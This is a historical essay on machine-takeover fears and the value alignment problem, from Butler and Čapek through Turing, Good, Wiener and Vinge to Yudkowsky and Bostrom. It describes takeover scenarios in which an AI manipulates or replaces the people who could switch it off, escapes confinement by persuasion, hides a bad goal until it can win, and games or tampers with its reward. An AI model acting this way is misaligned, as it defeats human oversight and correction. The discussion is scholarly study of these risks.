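# The value alignment problem and earlier accounts of machine takeover

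## What is being compared: takeover, objectives and values

The value alignment problem is the problem of making a machine's objective match what people value, when people cannot fully state what they value. Since about 2014 it has been the main explanation for why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous. The fear that machines could come to rule people is much older, and for most of its history people gave other reasons for it.

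In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He expected machines to end up with "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" because people would come to depend on them. In his account, every day more people spend their lives tending and improving machines, until they can no longer stop. His machines have no ambitions and no ill will, and he even thought they would treat people kindly.

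The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a quite different reason in a 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge. In his account, a machine does harm because somebody gave it the wrong thing to maximise, and this can happen even if nobody depends on the machine. If its only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, for example, it may invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

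To judge whether Russell's worry is a modern version of Butler's, we first need to define "takeover", "objectives" and "values", which people use loosely.

### Takeover, loss of control and existential risk

Takeover means that machines gain the power to decide what happens, and people cannot take it back. The term covers both a violent seizure and the slow drift Butler describes, which involves no fighting.

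Loss of control is a broader category than takeover. It means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems, whether they lose this ability suddenly or gradually. Every takeover involves a loss of control, but self-copying software that nobody can switch off is also out of control, even if it decides nothing important. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses the term for cases in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or even impossible, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A second summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, mentions abilities that could bring this about, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, neither of which Butler's route requires.

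Lawmakers don't agree on a definition of loss of control either. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both place duties on developers concerning loss of control, but the term covers a different range of outcomes in the EU code than in the International AI Safety Report.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential catastrophes from other catastrophes by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophe may strike a tenth of the world's population and still leave survivors who can rebuild, whereas an existential catastrophe is irreversible. The paper's examples include extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Humans could run such a regime, in which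 case it would be an existential catastrophe without a machine takeover. In Butler's future, machines do take over, but people live on in the position of horses and dogs, well fed and probably better off than before. This is an existential catastrophe on Grey and Segerie's definition because the disempowerment is permanent, though someone who cares only about how well people live might disagree.

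### Objectives, utility and preferences

An objective is what a system's choices tend to bring about across many situations. A chess program has the objective of winning in this sense, because its moves tend to lead to a win from almost any position. The definition concerns behaviour, so the program does not have to feel or desire anything.

AI researchers often make an objective precise with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. A consistent chooser then picks the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

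EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is the utility function.

Suppose a delivery robot has a utility function that gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time and 4 to a parcel that arrives late. If it keeps to the road, it has an even chance of being on time, so the road is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it cuts across the customer's flower bed, it has a 90% chance of being on time, so that route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and the robot takes it.

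The arithmetic is correct, and the probabilities may be accurate, but the function leaves out the customer's concern for the flowers. If we subtract 5 points for damaging them, the short cut is worth only 4.4 and the road is the better route. Better engineering does not fix this. If the robot could cross the bed and arrive on time 99 times in 100, the short cut would score 9.94 by the robot's function and 4.94 by the customer's. The robot would then favour the short cut more strongly than before, even though the customer would still reject it.

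Russell's Edge essay distinguishes being better at making decisions from making better decisions. Russell complains that AI research adopted from statistics and economics the habit of treating the utility function as supplied from outside. When the results are bad, researchers can then blame the function rather than the AI system, an excuse we would not accept from a person.

The flower bed example shows how a wrong utility function produces a bad choice, but it doesn't show how a takeover could happen. The robot has no great power and no reason to resist a customer who tries to stop it. An argument for takeover has to add both the power and a reason to resist.

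The customer in the example has preferences, which are rankings of outcomes, either as shown in choices or as they would be after reflection. These two rankings can differ. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and wish, on reflection, to stop. Preferences may also fail to fit any utility function. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no numbers assigned to the three drinks can reproduce those rankings. Russell grants that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of thinking about AI and human survival, John Burden and colleagues (2023) argue that human-level intelligence does not require maximising a utility function, since humans do not obviously do so. They leave open whether more capable machines would.

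Misalignment is a gap between what a system aims at and what the relevant people want. Burden and colleagues allow the values in question to be those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If the delivery company is happy with its punctual robot, the robot is aligned with its owner but misaligned with the customer.

### Written and learned objectives

A designer typed in the delivery robot's numbers, but many modern AI systems acquire their objectives through training. In training by reward, the system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many rounds the system scores well, although nobody has written down how it should behave.

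As early as 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good expected such a machine to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child.

The designer of a trained system still writes the rule for giving rewards. That rule scores behaviour during training, but the finished system may not aim at what the rule was meant to reward. If engineers train the delivery robot by rewarding it whenever it reaches a customer, and every customer in the training town has a green door, a robot that seeks customers and a robot that seeks green doors will earn the same reward. Their scores will differ only when they are sent to a town with red doors.

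So a system can fail to learn what its designers want in two ways. Researchers rewarded a system for hitting targets along the track of a simulated boat race, and it learned to circle and crash into the same targets indefinitely instead of finishing. The system learned what its reward favoured, but the reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. In the green doors example, the reward is sound but the robot has learned something else. Outer alignment is the task of getting the specification right, and inner alignment is getting the system to adopt it.

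Much of the literature does not distinguish between these things. Russell's essay uses "utility function", "reward function" and "goal" interchangeably. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists value functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents of utility functions. This does little to weaken Eckersley's argument, which concerns the difficulty of pursuing several goals that do not reduce to one another, but it causes more trouble when predicting what a trained system will do once it is powerful.

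*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws a more careful distinction, between a system whose only goal is to maximise expected reward and one whose utility function attaches value to states of affairs. The first kind might hijack its own reward signal. In the delivery case, a robot that aimed at reward would gain by tampering with the scoring program, while a robot that aimed at delivered parcels would gain nothing by it. But this distinction assumes that a system trained by reward ends up aiming at reward, and the robot that seeks green doors was trained by reward without coming to aim at it. Nobody can infer what a system learns to aim at from the reward rule, and finding out is partly a matter for experiment.

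### Four questions for any account

An account of how AI could endanger humanity owes its readers answers to four questions:

1. Where does the machines' power come from?
2. Why would they use it against human interests?
3. By what path do people lose control?
4. What remedy follows?

In Butler's account, machines get their power from people, who build, feed and keep improving them, and people lose control a little each day. He gives no reason why machines would act against human interests, because he thinks they could take over without one. His remedy is to destroy every machine immediately, and he says that if this is impossible, people's servitude has already begun.

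Russell is strongest on a question that Butler leaves alone, which is why a machine would act against human interests. His answer is that its utility function leaves out things that people care about. He therefore proposes building machines that learn what people value, for instance by watching what they do. In his account, a machine's power comes from its skill at making decisions. The 2015 essay gives little detail about the path to disaster, and moves quickly from misaligned values and growing capability to "species-ending problems". Russell is slightly more specific in a short comment written a little earlier, where he notes that a highly capable decision maker could reach billions of screens and most of our infrastructure through the internet.

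Keeping the questions apart helps to show which argument an objection applies to. For example, the objection that machines will never hate us does not count against Butler, whose machines hate nobody, or against Russell.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raises a more interesting objection in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He asks readers to imagine cheap, 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people, sent out either by disaffected teenagers or terrorists, or by an AI program. Lanier thinks the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. In his view, the sensible response is to stop such drones from spreading, and talk of autonomous algorithms taking over the world lets people avoid that uncomfortable political problem.

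This is a good challenge to anyone who explains a machine's power by its intelligence alone, because software needs some way of acting on the world. But Lanier assumes that the same drones would do the same things in both versions, which is part of what is in dispute. If a program could obtain more drones than the teenagers could, or out-plan the people sent to collect them, it would matter a great deal who was directing them. Lanier also says that no algorithm was good enough to run the drones "for the time being", but that reply is about 2014 and does not answer the argument itself.

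### A short chronology

The main accounts appeared in this order:

- 1863: Butler predicts that machines will gain supremacy over the people who tend them.
- 1951: the British mathematician Alan Turing says in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.
- 1960: the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warns that people who cannot interrupt a fast machine had better be sure of the purpose they put into it.
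- 1965: Good describes an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine ability that follows once machines can design better machines.
- 1993: the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years and a runaway that nobody can control.
- 2008: the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.
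- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Russell, commenting on Lanier's essay, writes of "the value alignment problem".
- 2016: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues publish a mathematical model in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are.
- 2025: Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

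Takeover accounts and alignment accounts overlap in time. In four pages, Wiener both warns about the purpose put into the machine and says that the machine dominance Butler foresaw is coming nearer. Five years later, Good described an intelligence explosion, but in his famous passage he addresses the machine's purposes only in the proviso that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A generation after Wiener, Vinge considered building rules of conduct into a superhuman mind. He rejected the idea because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. By 2025 writers were again discussing the gradual loss of human influence, and Grey and Segerie put such systemic risks in a separate category alongside misalignment.

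Burden and colleagues call the alignment problem a refinement of older fears, such as those in Butler's letter and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. That describes the line from Wiener to Russell well enough, but it is harder to apply to Butler. His machines had no purpose for anyone to get wrong, so choosing one more carefully would not have addressed his fear.

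## Earlier accounts: machines outgrow, outthink and replace people

Butler wrote his letter to The Press less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and he borrowed Darwin's idea that plants and animals evolve because some variants survive and others die out. He argued that machines evolve in a similar way because people keep the useful ones and discard the rest. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. In a footnote he adds that human selection works faster than nature's, so machines carry fewer useless leftover parts than animals do.

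In Butler's account, machines gain power by being useful. Somebody wanted every improvement, and people want machines that can regulate themselves. Butler thinks this ability will be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

Butler also gives a reason for expecting the machines to be kind. They need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, so they would suffer if humanity disappeared. But he admits that machines may one day reproduce without help, and that people will work towards this, since nothing would please "our infatuated race" more than a fertile union between two steam engines. The kindness may therefore not last, and Butler never says how machines would treat people they no longer needed.

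It's hard to know how seriously to take Butler. He was a sheep farmer at the time, and he claims in his letter that eating meat has, on balance, made animals happier. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. His view of machines also kept changing. In an 1865 essay, machines are extra limbs that make people stronger and cleverer. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), they are closer to parasites. People pay for machines that "breed" better and better, while human bodies, with less and less to do, may waste away. People choose which machines survive in all three works, but that alone does not settle whether they should fear the result, which is comfortable captivity in the letter, human improvement in the essay and decay in the novel.

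### Revolt and replacement

The best-known version of machine takeover is the revolt, which owes a great deal to the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose 1921 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". The robots in the play are manufactured workers who gain power by doing all the work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, summarises the plot: the robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the whole human race except for one survivor.

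In Čapek's play, the robots rebel because one of the factory's scientists has made some of them more like humans, and they come to resent taking orders from people they consider inferior. This motive works on stage because the audience already knows why a servant might hate a master. As a forecast, it depends on someone giving machines human pride, and if that is the danger, people can avoid it by not building machines that way.

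George Eliot had already imagined machines replacing people without a revolt. In a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), machines learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the less skilled out of work first and eventually the most gifted too, and humanity gradually disappears. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that her machines are not conscious, yet they go on carrying out delicate and complicated operations on a silent planet with no people left. Eliot's machines have no more reason to harm people than Butler's do, but they replace people because they are better at everything.

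### Turing: machines outthink us

Alan Turing gave two talks in 1951 that touched on the subject. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" he supposes that thinking machines are possible and asks what would follow. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would probably soon overtake us. He concludes that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Turing's brief argument does not explain why greater intelligence would lead to control, and he proposes no remedy.

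In the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he says that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Earlier in the "heretical" talk, Turing proposes educating a machine as one would a child. The teacher would have two keys, one representing pleasure and the other pain, and the machine would come to treat other things as desirable because they had often gone along with pleasure. Such a machine would get its aims from training. In the same short paper, Turing predicts that machines will take control, but he does not ask what a machine with aims acquired in this way would do once it was in charge.

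Turing may not have meant the prediction literally. The Oxford University Press blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents him as making fun of both the prophets of doom and the utopians, and treats his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony. Some of its evidence is weak. It combines the two talks, so that *Erewhon* seems to introduce a joke about pigs and rats superseding us, which comes from the other talk. It also reports that Turing called the prospect "remote", though his full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that it could certainly give us anxiety.

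Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, finds a serious purpose behind the irony in both passages. On this reading, Turing's targets were intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. Thinking machines would surpass them and turn them into ordinary people. Turing hoped that individuals, rather than large corporations or states, would educate the machines, which would spread power more widely. If Gonçalves is right, "take control" was partly a taunt, although Turing sincerely believed that such machines were possible. Either way, Turing left out steps in the argument that intelligent machines would take control.

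### Good: the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, supplied some of those steps. The best-known version is from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than people are.
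3. It designs a better machine, which can design a better one still.
4. Machine ability grows explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends heavily on step 1, which Good defended in several places. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He concluded that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only slightly more again. In 1965 he used similar reasoning against the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man when there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who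 could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

He also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that it could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

Good says that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it would depends on how much better each machine is than the one before. If every machine is 50% more capable than its designer, then after ten rounds the latest machine is about 58 times as capable as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain starts at 50% and halves each round, no machine will ever be more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first. In both cases each machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but only the first case is an explosion. We can't tell from Good's argument which case we are in.

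His dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not to happen before the end of the century. He was more accurate about the design, expecting the first such machine to use a very large artificial neural network. The wrong dates do not refute his argument, but they are a reason to be cautious about the word "unquestionably" in it.

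In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected machine brains to be of little use until they neared a critical size. He thought the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He may have been the first to both predict the explosion and propose a way to slow it.

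### Good on keeping control

Good was more ambivalent about ultraintelligent machines than he seems when people quote him as a prophet of doom, as they often do. According to Gizmodo, people usually leave out the first sentence of his 1965 paper, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and his proviso that the machine be docile. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

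Under the docility condition, we would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but we can rely on its answer only if it is already under control, or at least well disposed towards us. So something has to make it docile before it gives any advice.

On the last page of his 1959 lecture, Good wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing will be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wrote of machines that were "properly motivated". He answered the objection that a machine which feels neither pleasure nor pain cannot have motives by saying that homing missiles behave as if they had them. None of these papers explains how to give a machine the right aim.

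By 1970 Good was more worried, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. He also considered the suggestion that people could always cut the power, in a passage that lukeprog quotes at length. In his account, the machine could recommend who should operate it, and suggest that they be well paid and old enough not to worry about losing their jobs. Next it could replace the operators with robots. It could encourage the public to laugh at its opponents and later, if necessary, have those opponents imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the machine's motivation, as we do with politicians.

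This is a much better argument than Turing's "therefore" because it describes how machines could take over. It also shows how software could act on the world without weapons. The machine gives advice, people take it because it is usually good, and by the time somebody tries to turn the machine off, a robot is guarding the switch. But Good assumes, without explaining why, that the machine would try to stay on, as most of us would in its place.

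### Cade and Moravec: nobody can afford to stop

In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade explained why governments might hand machines that much power despite the danger. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, Cade argues that a state that has built a superhuman machine will want its help with major decisions of national policy. Restricting what the machine is allowed to know would make those decisions worse, but without restrictions the state would have practically surrendered control of the country to it. Any major nation led by such a machine would quickly come to dominate the world, so sooner or later somebody will build one. The other powers must then follow or submit, and Cade expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the Earth.

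A state that hands over its decisions to a machine gains the advantage if its rival holds back. If the rival goes ahead, a state that holds back loses its independence. Handing over therefore looks better whatever the rival does, provided that the state's leaders would rather obey their own machine than a foreign one. Cade assumes they would, although a government that really expected its machine to become a dictator might not see much difference.

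Good had found the same situation encouraging. He wrote in 1962 that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which was "a possible route to world government". He wanted the United Nations to control the resulting oracle. Both men expect machine power to end up in one place, but they disagree about whether anyone will still supervise it.

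Cade's argument requires only that the machine govern better than the ministers it replaces, not that there be an intelligence explosion. The roboticist Hans Moravec required even less in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he says that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competitive situations. He agreed that they threaten our existence, but lukeprog also quotes his reason for going ahead. Moravec argued that a culture that stands still will eventually meet a disaster it cannot handle, such as a deadly virus or an asteroid, and that a bigger and more capable culture has a better chance of surviving, even if machines make up more and more of it. He thought of the machines as our descendants, as the book's title suggests. If one accepts that, their succession is not clearly a loss, and Moravec offers no remedy because he does not want one.

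### Vinge: why confinement fails

Vernor Vinge also thought that competition made the outcome unavoidable. He argued that every advance in automation brings such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

The remaining option is to build the machine and confine it. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested using physical confinement or built-in rules so that people could examine the machine's results and use them safely. Vinge objected that rules would make a machine less competitive. Against physical confinement, he offered a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house, with limited data access to the outside, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. You have about a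 year to think for every half minute that passes for them. Vinge had little doubt that within a few of your years you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

A mind that is merely fast, which Vinge calls "weakly superhuman", would be the easier kind to confine. He doubts that speeding up a dog's mind would ever produce a human insight, and he expects a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours in a similar way. People trying to confine it would then be dealing with a mind that was cleverer than theirs as well as faster.

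The thought experiment shows that confinement is weak if the prisoner can still give advice. But it assumes that the prisoner wants to escape because the reader would. A person would want to leave the house because they have a life outside it. A machine that answers questions might have no such wish, and then its extra speed would only mean quicker answers. Drexler's proposal has a serious problem if the machine has some reason to get out, but Vinge does not give one.

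Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might also come from connecting people closely to computers. He had hoped this would be safer than building a machine, but he ended up unsure, because millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than an enhanced human.

### The missing motive

By 1993, the parts of a serious argument were in print, though no single author had put them together. Machines that can design machines may improve faster than people can follow. States and companies that hold back will lose ground to those that go ahead, which will come to depend on machine decisions they cannot check. When they want to take those decisions back, they may find that the machine has chosen the people who guard its off switch.

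The argument from an intelligence explosion is the weaker part, because it depends on a rate of improvement that nobody had measured. The arguments from competition and dependence assume much less, since people already adopt tools they cannot do without because their rivals have them. Present-day writers have revived the dependence argument without the explosion. These accounts explain rather well how machines could end up with the power to decide what happens.

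They are much weaker on what the machines would do with that power. Čapek gives his robots a human motive. Cade's mechanical dictator could in principle be a good ruler. Vinge compares our position to that of animals under human rule, and says an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But people treat animals as they do because they want things such as meat, labour and company. The comparison shows how a stronger party with human wants might behave, but not whether the machines would have those wants, which is what we need to know.

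This is why writers who agreed that machines would become stronger than us could disagree so widely about what came next. Butler expected kind masters, Čapek a massacre and Moravec worthy heirs. Arguments about speed, competition or dependence can't settle which of them was right, because that depends on what the machines aim at. Good was the one who said so, in 1959, a year before Wiener warned about the purpose we put into a machine. He gave it one sentence, at the end of a lecture about artificial neurons, and wrote as if an engineer could simply install the aim of serving human beings.

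## From Wiener to Bostrom: a powerful machine with the wrong purpose

Wiener first gave his warning about purposes in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and Science published a version the following May. He begins with the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Those who held this belief often took it to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He says they had therefore dismissed Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

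Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored each legal move by weighing factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and changed the weights to those that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

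In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener names the programmer as Arthur Samuel of IBM. He admits that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some practice. But Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program by then beat Samuel consistently.

Samuel had written the program's rules and still could not foresee how it would play. Wiener concluded that people may not understand a machine's strategy until long after the machine has carried it out. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

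### Winning on points

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Its builders would have to train it on a war game whose rules define victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

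This machine can do harm without rebelling or being cleverer than a general. Wiener compares it to the magic in old stories, which grants what people literally ask for instead of what they mean. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a charm to wish for £200 and receive it from their son's employer after the son dies in an accident at the factory.

*God and Golem, Inc.* gives a reason why the game's designers might leave survival out of the definition of victory. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the designers would have to guess at the damage. Wiener thought that generals and missile companies would benefit from low guesses. A wrong purpose can therefore come from an institution's interests as well as from a programmer's oversight.

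A wrong purpose does not always lead to catastrophe. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns about the unsaleable bottles six months after he should have stopped production. The factory's goal is as badly chosen as the war machine's, but it ruins only one man, and nothing prevents him from turning the factory off.

Wiener's warning allows for this difference. It applies to machines that we cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, because they act so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the information to intervene in time. Wiener says we had better be sure that the purpose of such a machine is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

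People can avoid the disaster by giving the machine the right purpose or by making sure they can still interfere. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically controlled car unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He had less faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised.

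An article in Scientific American quotes Wiener's warning but leaves out the clause about speed and irrevocability. It then argues that a machine with any purpose will try to preserve itself, since it cannot achieve the purpose if it is dead. In Wiener's warning, people cannot interfere because they are too slow, whereas in the newer argument the machine stops them.

### The clever slave

Wiener did think that machines might come to dominate their owners, but for a different reason. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines operate at a higher and higher "psychological level".

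Wiener treats the slave and the war machine as parts of one problem, although their causes differ. The Greek slave dominates his Roman master because he has wishes of his own, which the war machine lacks. More obedience would have helped the Roman, but it would not help a country whose war machine already follows its rules to the letter. In both cases, the people nominally in charge cannot follow the reasoning done on their behalf, which may be why Wiener saw no need to separate them.

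Samuel published a reply in Science in September 1960. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from them. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still disagrees with Wiener, calling his concern with the dangers of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified".

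This is a fair reply to the comparison with a slave, which depends on the machine having something like a will, but a poor reply to the war game, where the machine follows its instructions exactly and the instructions are wrong. Samuel also concedes that a program can derive subsidiary intentions from the one it was given, but he seems not to notice that these may include some its programmer never considered.

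### Written rules in fiction

If a machine's purpose is the problem, one obvious remedy is to write a better one. Novelists had been testing this idea since the 1940s. Isaac Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the other two. The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have a single Prime Directive, which lukeprog quotes as "to serve and obey and guard men from harm".

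Williamson's machines have a directive to obey people and guard them from harm. They carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists. The two duties conflict whenever somebody wants to do something risky, and the machines then put guarding people first. Asimov's laws rank these duties explicitly, which the directive does not, but they also put protection above obedience.

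In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy extend the first law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They conclude that humanity would suffer without them and quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence. One character finds this horrible and another thinks it may be wonderful.

A novelist decides how the rules will fail, so these stories aren't evidence of how likely failure is. But they show that ranking the rules is not enough, because the outcome depends so much on what counts as harm. They also describe machines that take over while trying to follow their makers' instructions, which is closer to Wiener's war machine than to Čapek's resentful robots.

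### Friendly AI

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build safe advanced AI. Burden and colleagues quote his "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky thought this power was unavoidable because such an AI could improve itself so quickly, and that the remaining question was what the AI would choose to do with it.

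Butler and Cade spent most of their effort explaining how machines would come to hold power, whereas Yudkowsky largely took that power for granted and concentrated on the machines' purpose. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a generally benevolent system whose actions benefit humanity on the whole.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) want to find an AI that prefers to be Friendly in the first place. They reject the idea of adding a conscience that restrains an AI against its own preferences, so Friendly AI was not meant to work like Asimov's laws. They say Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. In the same way, an AI that can rewrite itself will judge each change by its current goals, so a Friendly one should stay Friendly.

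By the same reasoning, an AI with a bad goal would refuse a pill that made it good. That makes the first choice of goal extremely important, but the paper recognises that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper therefore suggests giving the AI the aim of doing what we would ask for if we knew more and thought faster.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached similar conclusions a few years earlier. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) says that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. The risks it describes include a "well-meaning team of programmers" making a big mistake in the goal system, and a team succeeding in making the superintelligence serve only themselves. Bostrom nevertheless recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could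 help protect humanity from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

### The argument in full

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas together in 2014. With the contributions of Yudkowsky and Omohundro, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines will come to far exceed human ability, and the last part of the rise may be a sudden jump.
2. The first machine to get there will have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to get its way against all opposition.
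3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. What people value is complicated, so the goal that designers give a machine will probably leave out something important.
5. Very different goals give a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal and gain resources (instrumental convergence).
6. A machine with a bad goal has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so testing will not expose it in time (the treacherous turn).
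7. The likely result, unless people take special care, is a takeover that humanity may not survive.

The idea of a sudden jump in machine intelligence comes from Good. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect a fast rise even though they accept that improvements may get harder to find. If software is what holds AI back, there may be plenty of spare hardware to run many fast copies by the time somebody writes the right program. This is another reason to expect a fast rise, besides Good's mechanism of machines designing better machines, but it still doesn't establish a rate.

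The decisive advantage depends on a sudden jump in capability, because a machine that gains in days what its rivals would need years to match could be what Bostrom calls "unrivalled". He adds that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out, much as Vinge's prisoner does.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allows exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

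This definition helps Bostrom answer the objection that a truly rational being would recognise what is morally right and act on it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. A machine might also plan superbly while being unable to grasp moral truths.

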